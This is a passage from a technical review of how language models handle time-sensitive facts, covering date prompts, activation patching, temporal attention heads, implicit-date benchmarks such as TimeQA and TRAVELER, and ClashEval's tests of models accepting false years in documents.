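Putting a short date in front of the plain question, as in "In 2013: Who is the head of state of France?", moved the new name ahead in 61 to 81 percent of the conflicts. By definition, the new name wins in every conflict when the question is worded "As of 2013, who was...", because Hossain and colleagues used that wording to select the cases. The shorter prefix tests whether the result holds when the wording changes.

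Telling models to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact worked less well, at 15 to 42 percent. This test is somewhat unfair, because the newer of the two holders may also have left by now.

All of these figures compare the probabilities of two given names. When the models wrote their own answers, the new name appeared at most 21 percent of the time under any method, and 1 to 15 percent with the date prefix. Many outputs named nobody, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Hossain and colleagues reasonably attribute this to their use of base models, but it means their experiment can't show how often a user would receive the old name.

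*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) looked at written answers from much larger and newer models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, which changed the correct province for thousands of addresses. The study asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to. At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning they gave the new province for at least half of the test addresses when the question mentioned the reform. On plain questions, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11 percent of the time. Adding only a date to the question raised that rate to as much as 100 percent.

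Even the strongest models partly showed this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right successor for all 29 provinces that had merged into another, but when asked plain questions about 80 individual addresses, it gave the new province alone for only 41.

The position of the date also mattered. When today's date was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) and reasoning was off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses. When the question itself included an "as of" date and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

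One weakness is that many of the questions contain the old province, which a model could copy. The test of where to put the date leaves the province out, but its questions still name a district, and Vietnam abolished its districts in the same reform. A model could reasonably take such a question to be about the period before the reform. Even so, the results make it unlikely that only small base models favor old facts over newer ones they have learned.

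### Changing the answer from inside the model

A prompt can show that the new name is in memory, but not how the model arrives at the old one. Hossain and colleagues investigated this with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for each token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the dated question and save the activations at the last token of the prompt in one layer.
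2. Run the plain question and overwrite the activations at the same place with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see which name is now more probable.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

If the new name moves ahead of the old one, the copied activations carried enough information to change the answer. Patching the best layer moved the new name ahead in 72 to 85 percent of the conflicts. That layer was always late in the network, and patches in roughly the first 60 percent of the layers had almost no effect.

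The high success rate is less impressive than it looks. In Llama, patching works best at the last layer, where the activations fully determine the model's prediction of the next token. Copying them from the dated run therefore amounts to copying the first token of that run's answer, and Hossain and colleagues had selected cases in which the dated run favored the new name. The failure of early patches is more informative, because it suggests that the effect of the date reaches the end of the prompt only in the later layers.

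Their second experiment changes the activations without copying them from a dated run of the same question. For each kind of office, the researchers took the difference between the activations for the dated and plain questions and averaged it over many conflicts:

Δ = average of [h(q, c) − h(q)]

h stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The researchers then added a multiple of Δ while the model processed the plain question. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length. If any disturbance of that size could flip the answer, the random vector should work as well as the multiple of Δ.

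| Model | Patching, best layer | Date prefix | Averaged direction | Random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 72.3% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 85.1% | 78.2% | 61.7% | 17.7% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 82.4% | 79.4% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 81.6% | 80.5% | 38.2% | 31.2% |

Hossain and colleagues report that the averaged direction flips 29 to 62 percent of the conflicts, while a random direction flips 18 to 31 percent. These ranges don't show how much the gap varies between models. The averaged direction does clearly better in the two Qwen models, but only by 5 points in Mistral and 7 in Llama. If a random direction can flip a fifth or a quarter of the conflicts, the model must have given the two names similar probabilities in many of them.

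The averages in the table include the cases the researchers then tested. On office-holders kept out of the averaging, the edit still recovered 32 to 54 percent, but it also changed 15 to 22 percent of answers on records without a conflict. It worked at least as well in the third or fourth layer, where patching had failed, as in the late layers, so it doesn't show that the preference for old names is in the late layers.

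Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, had more control over what their models had learned. They trained one copy of a model on invented biographies that contradicted each other, for example about which university a person attended, and another copy on biographies without contradictions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies grew steadily more certain of an answer until about layer 40. The copy trained on contradictions then became less certain.

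Pham and colleagues then patched activations from the clean copy into the conflicted one. With invented people, patching the best layer flipped 62 percent of answers in Llama 3.2 and 59 percent in Qwen 3. With facts about real subjects, which the models had also seen in earlier training, the rates fell to 43 and 27 percent. They found no single set of components that handled most conflicts. They tentatively suggest that separate components recall each version of a fact, and that the model gives whichever version is more strongly activated.

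### Parts of a model that respond to dates

Researchers have also looked for the components that let a year affect the answer. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They found a few heads that mattered for facts with a year attached but not for timeless ones, and called them temporal heads.

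Switching off two such heads in Llama 2 lowered the average probability of the right answer to dated questions from 29.7 to 25.6 percent. The average for timeless facts barely changed, from 61.8 to 61.7 percent. In Phi-3-mini, switching off one head lowered the average for dated facts from 35.4 to 26.0 percent. These heads contribute to the recall of dated facts, but the models keep most of that recall without them.

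The same heads also responded, less strongly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't react only to digits. In one example, Park and colleagues took a head's output from prompts about 2009 and added it to a question the model had answered with "Vladimir Putin". The answer changed to "Dmitry Medvedev", who was Russia's president in 2009.

The year can affect the answer through the subject's name or directly at the end of the prompt, and models differ in which route they rely on. Elbadry and colleagues copied activations between questions that differed only in the year, one position at a time. In Llama 2 and Mistral, copying the activations at the subject's name restored nearly all of the right answer's lead. In Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and two Gemma 2 models, it restored about 1 percent, while copying those at the end of the prompt restored 86 percent or more. They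 attribute the difference to the formatting tokens that these four models place between the question and the answer, where information about the year can collect instead.

In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) studied components smaller than whole heads and layers. Each layer has a part that processes every token separately, and that part's units tend to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate that part. It has many more units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret.

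In Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, Govindan and colleagues found 31 features that responded to years in general, such as four-digit numbers beginning with 20. Other features responded only to a particular year. Some of these also linked the year to events from that year, including one that responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic.

To test whether the model needs the 31 general features, the researchers reversed and doubled their activations, which is harsher than switching them off. For questions about 2020, the overlap with the model's usual dated answers, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.38. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74, so the general features matter for dated recall. But the score also fell below the 0.51 that the model got when the year was missing, and answers from other periods became more probable,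 so the treatment did other damage besides making the model ignore the year.

Adding a year by amplifying its features was much less effective. It raised the score for 2020 from 0.07 to 0.18 and the score for 2024 from 0.08 to 0.09. Writing the year in the question gave 0.35 for 2020. Govindan and colleagues think amplifying the features across almost the whole prompt may have blurred the signal. The same researchers had more success editing the lower layers of Llama 2 in an earlier paper, *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025), which reports results similar to those of further training.

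### Detecting a conflict

These edits would be of little practical use unless a system could identify which questions need them. Hossain and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect conflicts from the activations for the plain question. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the classifier scored between 0.47 and 0.66 on office-holders absent from its training data. At the threshold they used, it detected only 3 to 23 percent of the conflicts.

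Elbadry and colleagues report a much better AUROC, from 0.83 to 0.95, but on a different task, predicting whether a fact has changed since the model's training ended. Because the change came after training, the new answer is usually not in the model's memory, and the classifier must rely on indirect signs of the change. It could signal that a system should search for newer information, but it was not built to find cases where a date in the question would be enough to get the new answer.

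## Questions that state the date and questions that leave it to be worked out

Models usually score lower when a question names an event instead of a date, as in "Who was West German chancellor when the Berlin Wall fell?" These questions also make it harder to tell whether a model is following its context or its memory, because it can take the date from one and the name from the other.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

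Researchers call such questions implicit, but they use the word in two ways. In the first sense, a question is implicit if it refers to a time without giving its date. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller et al., 2025) sorts these references to time by what a reader needs to know, and adds vague ones, which have no exact date.

| Kind | Example | What the reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common knowledge | "at Christmas 2023" | The date of Christmas |
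| Relative to the moment of speaking | "yesterday" | Today's date |
| Relative to another time | "two days before Christmas 2022" | The date of Christmas, and a subtraction |
| Personal knowledge | "on Tom's birthday" | A private fact about Tom |
| Vague | "recently" | A sense of how long ago still counts as recent |

The fall of the Berlin Wall belongs in the first row, although fewer people know its date than that of Christmas.

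The second use comes from work on TimeQA, the dataset for which Chen and colleagues defined time-sensitive questions. Here the question states a year explicitly, but its connection to the passage is implicit because the passage never mentions that year. In one of their examples, the question is which team LeBron James played for in 2007, and the evidence in his Wikipedia article is "Cleveland Cavaliers (2003–2010)". A search for "2007" would miss this line, so the reader has to notice that 2007 falls between the two years.

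The same paper can use "implicit" in both senses. In *Question Answering as Programming for Solving Time-Sensitive Questions*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe the time information in TimeQA's harder questions as implicit. They also leave "implicit questions" out of two other datasets, because a model would first have to find out when some event happened.

Models can fail on the two kinds of question for different reasons. A model may be unable to name the chancellor if it doesn't have the date the Wall fell, however well it compares dates. Even with the evidence in its context, a model will fail the LeBron James question if it can't determine that 2007 lies between 2003 and 2010.

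### One question, two steps, two sources

A model can answer the Berlin Wall question by first dating the fall of the Wall and then identifying who was chancellor at the time. If its memory is accurate, it will get November 1989 and Helmut Kohl, who was chancellor from October 1982 to October 1998.

Suppose a passage in the prompt falsely dates the fall to November 1979 and mentions no chancellor. A model that takes the date from the passage and the chancellors from memory will answer "Helmut Schmidt", who held the office from May 1974 to October 1982. The false date changes the answer to a name that isn't in the passage, which a planted name can't do.

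The answer "Kohl" is no easier to interpret. The model may have rejected the false date, or it may never have dated the event, since so many texts about the fall of the Wall mention Kohl that the model could link the two directly. If the error in the passage were smaller, the model might also accept the false date and still answer "Kohl". He was already chancellor in November 1982, so the answer changes only if the passage dates the fall at least eight years too early.

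The ambiguity gets worse if the passage supplies the dates for both steps. Suppose it moves every date back ten years, so that the Wall falls in November 1979, Schmidt governs from 1964 to 1972, Kohl from 1972 to 1988, and Gerhard Schröder from 1988 to 1995.

| Source for the date of the fall | Source for the chancellors' terms | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory (1989) | Memory | Kohl |
| Passage (1979) | Memory | Schmidt |
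| Memory (1989) | Passage | Schröder |
| Passage (1979) | Passage | Kohl |

A model that ignores this passage gives the same answer as one that follows all of it. The explicit question "Who was West German chancellor in November 1989?" distinguishes the two, because a model that relies on memory would answer Kohl and one that follows the passage would answer Schröder.

Some wrong answers come from memory alone. A model that confuses the fall of the Wall with its construction in 1961 will answer "Konrad Adenauer". An experimenter can find the source of an error by asking about each step separately, without the passage: when the Wall fell, who was chancellor in November 1979, and who was chancellor in November 1989. If the model gets all three right but answers "Schmidt" to the full question when given the passage, the false date is the likely cause.

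It is also unclear how the model should answer. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the passage that only misdates the fall is irrelevant because it entails nothing about chancellors, so the model should answer "Kohl" from memory. But someone who trusted the passage and knew the chancellors' terms would answer "Schmidt". The rule was not written for answers that combine a passage with memory.

### TimeQA's easy and hard questions

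Chen and colleagues built TimeQA by taking facts with start and end dates from Wikidata and matching them to Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers checked the results and revised about 42 percent of the time spans. The researchers used templates to turn the facts into roughly 20,000 easy and 20,000 hard questions.

A question is easy if its date is the start or end of a span, since the article is likely to mention that date, and hard if the date falls inside the span. If a person held a post from June 1775 to June 1778, a question about July 1776 is hard. *Fusing Temporal Graphs into Transformers for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Su, Howard and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about George Washington's position between 1776 and 1780. A question about 1788 would be easy, because the article mentions that a college elected him chancellor that year.

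The best system in 2021 was FiD, a model that reads an article in short pieces and combines them when it writes the answer. After training on TimeQA, it matched the reference answer exactly on 60.5 percent of the easy questions and 46.8 percent of the hard ones. People scored about 87 percent on the hard set.

The real gap is probably smaller than the reported figure of nearly 14 points. Su and colleagues could not reproduce the score on the easy questions, even after extensive tuning. They got 55.3 percent on the easy questions and 45.2 percent on the hard ones, a gap of about 10 points. *MTGER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 58.1 and 49.8 percent for the same kind of model, averaged over three runs, a gap of about 8 points.

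Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on the same questions without training it on them. From memory alone, it scored 24.6 percent on the easy questions and 21.7 percent on the hard ones. When they gave it the paragraph with the answer and a few paragraphs on either side, it scored 48.0 percent on the easy questions and 33.7 percent on the hard ones.

The gap between easy and hard questions was only 3 points without a passage and 14 points with one. This makes sense because whether a question is easy or hard depends on which dates the article mentions, and a model answering from memory doesn't see the article. The right paragraphs helped about twice as much when they mentioned the date in the question. Anyone who measures how well a model uses context should therefore check how closely the dates in the questions match those in the passages.

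Zhu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the text that their own system had gathered, piece by piece, until that system signaled that it could answer. With this text, GPT-3.5 scored 22.0 and 18.5 percent, slightly worse than with no text. It apparently had trouble picking out the right answer among other names and dates.

Their own method leaves the comparison of dates to an ordinary computer program. The language model turns the question into a structured record and does the same for each possible answer in the text, including its start and end dates. The program discards any record whose date does not appear in the text. If the question specifies a whole period, it then scores each remaining record by how well its period overlaps with the one in the question:

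score = [min(Qₑ, Xₑ) − max(Qₛ, Xₛ)] / [max(Qₑ, Xₑ) − min(Qₛ, Xₛ)]

Q is the period in the question, X is the period in the record, and s and e mark the start and end. A question about LeBron James in 2007 covers 2007 to 2008. The record for Cleveland, his team from 2003 to 2010, scores (2008 − 2007) / (2010 − 2003), or 1/7. The record for Miami, his team from 2010 to 2014, scores (2008 − 2010) / (2014 − 2007), or −2/7. The negative score means the periods do not overlap, so the program chooses Cleveland.

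When given the right paragraphs, this method scored 52.6 percent on the easy questions and 46.7 percent on the hard ones. The program raised the hard score by 13 points and the easy score by less than 5, which suggests that GPT-3.5 often had the relevant dates but failed to compare them. A current model may not need the program, since GPT-5 was good at ordering events whose years it knew.

### Relative and vague dates

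TimeQA's facts come from Wikipedia, so a model may know some of the answers before it reads anything. Kenneweg and colleagues ruled this out by inventing all the events. Their prompts list between 5 and 100 household events, such as Tom eating risotto in the kitchen at 14:27 on 28 September 2023, and state the current date and time. The model then answers a question about the list, such as who watched a film in the living room yesterday. It cannot answer from memory, so a lower score for one kind of date must come from how it handles the question and the list.

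The 3,300 questions are divided equally between explicit dates, dates relative to the moment of speaking, and vague ones such as "some time ago".

| Model | Explicit | Relative to now | Vague |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma (7 billion parameters) | 84% | 34% | 26% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 75% | 58% | 45% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 84% | 64% | 42% |
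| Average | 84% | 58% | 39% |

The 26-point drop for relative dates helps explain why models did so much worse when Wallat and colleagues replaced a year with "5 years ago". Those models may have been using the wrong current year, but the prompt in TRAVELER states today's date, so the drop there must have another cause.

Longer lists of events also reduced accuracy more when the date was relative. From 5 events to 100, accuracy fell by 10 to 18 points for explicit dates and by 29 to 39 points for relative ones. If the models had only failed to work out what "yesterday" meant, they should have had the same problem with a short list. The extra loss suggests that they had trouble keeping track of the date while checking it against many events.

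The scores for vague dates are not comparable with the others, because these questions have no single correct answer. To score them, Kenneweg and colleagues asked native English speakers how well each expression fitted events from different times in the past, with 50 people for each type of event. Suppose Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago, and the question is whether he ate it "a long time ago". The survey gives a probability of 0 for the first meal and 0.75 for the second. The probability that the expression fits at least one of them is

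1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75

A model that answers "yes" therefore gets 0.75 points, and one that answers "no" gets 0.25. Even a perfect model could not get full marks on this question, so part of the drop to 39 percent comes from the scoring.

These four models are old, but newer ones also have trouble with relative dates. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems can answer questions about long conversations between a user and an assistant. The benchmark has 85 Russian dialogues, averaging about 340,000 characters each, and 1,543 questions, with an English translation of the whole set. Each day's conversation and each question is dated.

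In RUMBA, "implicit" describes the wording of the conversation, not the question. Suppose a user writes "I quit my job yesterday" on 4 June, and months later asks when she quit. The question contains no relative date, but the model has to combine "yesterday" with the date of that message to get 3 June.

Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the whole dialogue in the prompt. In both Russian and English, they were on average 30 percentage points less accurate when the evidence implied the time than when it stated it. The instructions told the models to convert relative expressions into dates, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the drop. Systems that searched the conversation for relevant parts had a smaller drop, 19 points in Russian and 22 in English.

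The 30-point difference is a rough estimate. In Russian, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 38 points. The comparison also uses different questions for each kind of evidence, and those with implicit evidence may be harder in other ways. The figure is an average over models whose overall accuracy in Russian ranged from 48 to 84 percent, so it doesn't show how much the best of them lost.

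Relative dates also create a problem for systems that retrieve short passages. If a system retrieves the sentence "the minister resigned last week" from a 2019 news article but leaves out the article's date, the model can't tell from the sentence when the minister resigned. A model that then gives the wrong year may still have read the passage correctly.

### Searching without a date

A missing date can also lead a retrieval system to the wrong documents. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *TempRetriever* using ArchivalQA, a set of questions about *New York Times* articles. The articles supply almost 20 million 100-word passages.

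A standard retriever turns the question and every passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. TempRetriever also turns the date in the question and each article's publication date into vectors, and combines them with the text vectors. A passage then ranks higher if both its content and its date fit the question. The two dates don't have to be identical, because newspapers often report an event some time after it happened.

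When a question stated a date, the top passage contained the answer 63.0 percent of the time with the standard retriever and 69.8 percent with the added dates. For questions with no time expression, which Abdallah and colleagues call implicit, a separate model first predicted the year. The standard retriever scored 41.9 percent on these questions, and the version that added the two vectors together scored 41.7 percent.

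The dates probably did not help because the year-guessing model usually guessed the wrong year. On test descriptions of events from 1987 to 2007, it was right only 20 percent of the time and off by 3.5 years on average. That is better than picking one of the 21 years at random, but a wrong year makes passages from the wrong period look more relevant. Abdallah and colleagues describe the method as better than the standard retriever on these questions too, but its lead of about 2 points on the validation set, which researchers use while developing a system, disappeared on the test set.

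The drop from 63.0 to 41.9 percent does not measure the effect of leaving out a date, because the two sets contain different questions and the implicit set had only 5,000 training questions, compared with about 62,000 for the explicit set. A fair test would ask the same questions with and without their dates.

For the Berlin Wall question, retrieval adds another step where the date can go wrong. If the retriever dates the event to 1985, it may return articles about West German politics that year. The model might still answer "Kohl", who was also chancellor then, and nobody would notice the mistake. With an event from early 1983, a date two years too early would bring up articles that name Schmidt.

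### Failures of knowledge and failures of reasoning

A low score on implicit questions can mean that the model lacks a fact or that it fails to combine facts it has. In the tests by Wallat and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the right year for 77 percent of events. If a model with that accuracy named the right office-holder for a stated year 80 percent of the time, it would get both steps right about 62 percent of the time, assuming the errors were independent. Its score could then be 18 points lower on implicit questions than on questions that state the year, even if it never failed to combine the facts it had. The actual gap would be smaller, since an error of a year or two often leaves the same person in office.

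In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) investigated which abilities tests of temporal reasoning depend on. Researchers often divide such tests into arithmetic, such as adding days to a date, and semantics, such as working out which event came first. If each were a single skill, training on one set of arithmetic questions should help with another. To check this, they trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The models gained 7 to 23 points on the type of question they had trained on, but their scores on the same type from a different benchmark changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points.

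The researchers then had GPT-4o rate how much each question required each of 18 abilities, including logical reasoning, work with numbers and several kinds of knowledge. The questions came from nine datasets, including TimeQA. After training on these questions, the models improved most on those that demanded knowledge or reading comprehension, even when the researchers had chosen training questions that demanded logic or arithmetic. Training on 428 difficult problems unrelated to time improved the models' logical and numerical reasoning but did not change their accuracy on the temporal questions.

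Abbood and colleagues conclude that knowledge matters more for these benchmarks than logic or arithmetic, but their measure of knowledge has a weakness. TimeQA supplies an article containing the answer, so a model may not need any knowledge of medieval history to answer a question about it. GPT-4o seems to have rated such questions as demanding knowledge anyway, because of their subject. When Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rated the same questions, its average rating for everyday knowledge was 1.6 levels lower on a scale from 0 to 5. The main result mostly held with the new ratings, but knowledge of the social sciences now improved most.

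Their conclusion also doesn't apply to every kind of implicit date. The household events in TRAVELER are invented, so a lack of facts about Tom or his risotto can't explain a model's poor performance. In TimeQA, using a program to compare the dates removed more than half of GPT-3.5's gap between easy and hard questions. Both results suggest that the difficulty lies in reasoning. But the Berlin Wall question also requires the model to know or find the date of the event. Abbood and colleagues did not compare explicit with implicit questions, so their results can't show how much of the difficulty comes from knowing or finding the date.

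A more direct way to separate the two causes is to keep only the questions for which the model gets each step right when asked about it separately, much as Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did for ordering events. Any remaining errors on the full question must then come from combining the steps.

Schumacher and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving implicit questions out of their experiments with altered passages. This kept failures of reasoning from looking like failures to use the context. But their results therefore do not cover cases like the Berlin Wall question with a false date in the passage, and there is little evidence on such cases. MenatQA, a 2023 dataset that Abbood and colleagues include, has passages in shuffled order and questions about alternative scenarios. Those questions test whether a model can reason from a stated assumption. The results are easier to interpret than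 those from a false date because the model has been told what to assume.

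## Moving the year in a document: the ClashEval experiment

Most tests of knowledge conflict plant a false name in a passage and check whether the model repeats it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that T5 models trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage often answered from memory instead. When the passage contained a planted answer, a model trained on Google search questions rarely gave that answer more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. A model trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time. Larger models relied more on memory. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio rose from below 0.15 in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 0.5 in the largest (11 billion).

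Much of this reliance on memory came from how the researchers had trained the models. The ratio was only 0.015 on search questions whose answers did not appear in the training data. Adding passages with swapped answers to the training set cut the ratio on training questions from 0.295 to 0.026. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 0.036 on search questions for another model, which was trained with several passages at a time.

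Swapping a name in a passage can also leave clues to the original. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, give the example of a text that names London as the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." When the researchers had ChatGPT write fluent false passages from scratch, models mostly accepted them. With two such passages and no other evidence, the memorization ratio was 0.04 for ChatGPT and 0.09 for GPT-4. With one passage supporting each answer, it rose to 0.43 and 0.65.

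So the quality of the falsehood matters. When the answer is a year, an experimenter can set the size of the error exactly without changing the rest of the passage.

### How the experiment works

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tests when a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one in a document. The benchmark covers drug doses, Olympic records, news, names, cities and years. The paper reports 1,294 questions, although the six sets it lists add up to 1,278. The answer to 200 of the questions is a year. GPT-4o wrote these 200 from Wikipedia articles, and one asks when a census counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi.

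For each question about a year, the researchers made ten false versions of the document, moving the answer 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 years earlier or later. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors between 0.1 and 10. They altered names and cities to three different degrees, for example changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

ClashEval's year questions ask for a year and contain no date to change, so they are not time-sensitive in the sense used so far. But they do create a direct conflict, because a model that copies from an altered document gives the wrong year, whereas the redated passages of Schumacher and colleagues still contained the right name.

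Three measures summarize the results. In their definitions, r(q) is the model's closed-book answer to question q, c is the document, and r(q|c) is the model's answer with the document in the prompt.

- Accuracy = P(r(q|c) is right, given that c or r(q) is right)
- Context bias = P(r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right)
- Prior bias = P(r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong)

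A model with a high context bias often replaces its own correct answer with a wrong one from the document, and a model with a high prior bias often keeps its own wrong answer when the document has the correct one. Using both measures keeps a model from scoring well by ignoring every document, since it would have no context bias but would never correct its mistakes. The written definitions of both biases also count wrong answers that match neither source, but the published rates exclude them.

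### Frank Thompson Jr. and five documents

In one example, the question is what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of the House Administration Committee. The correct answer is 1976. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 1975.

| Year in the document | Shift | GPT-4o's answer | Source it matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | −77 | 1975 | Memory |
| 1965 | −11 | 1965 | Document |
| 1976 | None | 1976 | Document |
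| 1987 | +11 | 1977 | Neither |
| 2053 | +77 | 1975 | Memory |

The model accepted the one-year correction and the error that moved the date back 11 years, but rejected both 77-year errors. Oddly, when the document said 1987, it answered 1977, which was neither the document's year nor the model's closed-book answer.

These shifts can't be among the ten that the paper describes, because steps of 20 years would give 1956 or 1996, never 1965 or 1987. The example still illustrates the idea.

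The example also shows how strict the measures are. GPT-4o's answer from memory, 1975, is off by a year and counts as wrong, so the four false documents count toward none of the three measures, and only the document with the correct year counts. A model that is off by one year clearly knows something about Thompson's career, but the scoring treats its answer the same as 1875.

### What the 2024 models did

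GPT-4o answered 54 percent of the year questions correctly from memory and 99 percent when given a correct document. Llama 3, a much smaller model, went from 16 to 97.5 percent. Both models could find the year in the document, so any failure to reject a false year had little to do with reading ability.

The next table includes all six kinds of question. Its first three columns of figures cover cases where only the model's own answer was right, and the last covers cases where only the document was right.

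| Model | Took the wrong document | Kept its right answer | Gave neither | Kept its wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 39% | 12% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 14% | 6% |

All of these models readily followed correct documents, but they also followed wrong ones far too often, at least if the aim is a true answer. By 2024 the problem was the opposite of the one in the T5 experiments.

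Another table in the same paper gives GPT-4o's context bias as 30.4 percent, not 61. For every model, both biases in that table are half the rates above, and accuracy is the average of the model's success rates in the two situations. The table apparently weights the two situations equally and divides each kind of error by all cases. Only the 61 percent figure fits the definition of context bias. By the table's measure of accuracy, a model that always copied the document would score 50 percent, as Llama 3 did. GPT-4o scored 61.5 and Claude Opus 74.3.

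The 61 percent is also an average over the small and large errors the researchers chose, so a benchmark with more small errors would have produced a higher number. The standard prompt told models to use the retrieved context to answer the question, so a model that repeated a false year was doing what the prompt asked. Its answer would count as correct under the rule of Li and colleagues, which puts relevant context before memory.

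GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed a false document less often when Wu and colleagues added four others on similar subjects. GPT-4o's rate fell from 58 percent (the baseline in this separate run) to 38 percent, and Claude Opus's fell from 29 to 24 percent. Both models also followed correct documents less often. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 90 to 87 percent, but Claude Opus's fell from 90 to 78 percent.

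### Larger errors and firmer memories

Models adopted fewer false years as the shift grew. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the share of answers that followed the document, and this share fell with distance for each kind of question. For the better models, the share started lower and fell faster.

A model might reject 1899 and accept 1965 for at least two reasons. The larger error is further from the year the model remembers, and it is also more likely to be obviously absurd. For example, a model could reject 2053 as the year Frank Thompson became a committee chairman without knowing anything about him, because that year is in the future. A line through all the shifts doesn't separate these two effects.

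In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran the experiment with shifts of up to 200 years and sorted the questions by how often the model answered correctly in 32 tries without a document. On questions it got right at least 85 percent of the time, the model quickly stopped following the document as the shift grew. On those it got right less than 30 percent of the time, or never, it still followed the document in more than 70 percent of cases at the largest shifts. One altered document dates the Lukhi census to 2106. If models rejected years only because they were absurd, they should have rejected years like this whether or not they could recall the right one.

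The same paper reports how often models gave the correct year despite the false document, including on questions they could not have answered from memory.

| Model | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 31% | 38% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 27% | 32% | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 8% | 18% | 7% | 23% | 25% |
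| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 5% | 3% | 13% | 12% | 15% |

When the year was shifted by 100 or 200 years, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored higher than Zhou and colleagues calculated they would if they ignored every false document and answered from memory. The calculated scores were between 42 and 50 percent. The false documents somehow seem to have helped.

A likely explanation is that a shift of 100 or 200 years leaves the last two digits unchanged. A model that reads "2106" can treat it as a misprint for 2006 and get the right answer without having remembered it. Other dates in the passage could also help it recover the correct year. With about 60 questions per shift, some of the difference may be chance. Still, anyone who uses shifted years to detect memory should avoid shifts of whole centuries, and ClashEval's own largest shift is exactly 100 years.

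Models followed the document less often when they were more confident in their closed-book answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the closed-book answer, and plotted the share of answers that followed the document against it. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45. With a slope of −0.45, a rise in the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the share by 0.45 × 0.4, or 18 percentage points. Confidence had a larger effect on year questions than on news questions, where the models had little prior knowledge.

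### Keeping the more confident answer

This suggests a simple correction, which is to ask the model the question with and without the document and keep the answer with the higher average token probability.

Comparing the probabilities directly favours the document, because models are nearly always confident when they can copy an answer. The researchers therefore also compared ranks. Suppose the model's closed-book answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70 percent of its closed-book answers. Its answer with the document has a probability of 0.97, higher than only 40 percent of its answers with documents. The closed-book answer is then chosen by rank, even though its probability is lower.

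The ranked version raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. Replacing answers at random until the prior bias was just as high gave only 57.5 percent, so the probabilities carry information. The published biases for this test are halved, like those in the accuracy table, so the figures here are doubled. GPT-4o's context bias fell from 61 to 21 percent, while its prior bias rose from 4 to 17. Llama 3's context bias fell from 53 to 22 percent, but its prior bias rose much more, from 4 to 38, so it now kept its own wrong answer more than a third of the time when the document was correct.

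Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often documents are wrong. Accuracy on ClashEval gives equal weight to cases where only the model is right and cases where only the document is. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the correction stops helping GPT-4o once the document is right in about 75 percent of disagreements, and stops helping Llama 3 at about 48 percent. A company that searches a well-kept collection of its own manuals would probably be better off without the correction.

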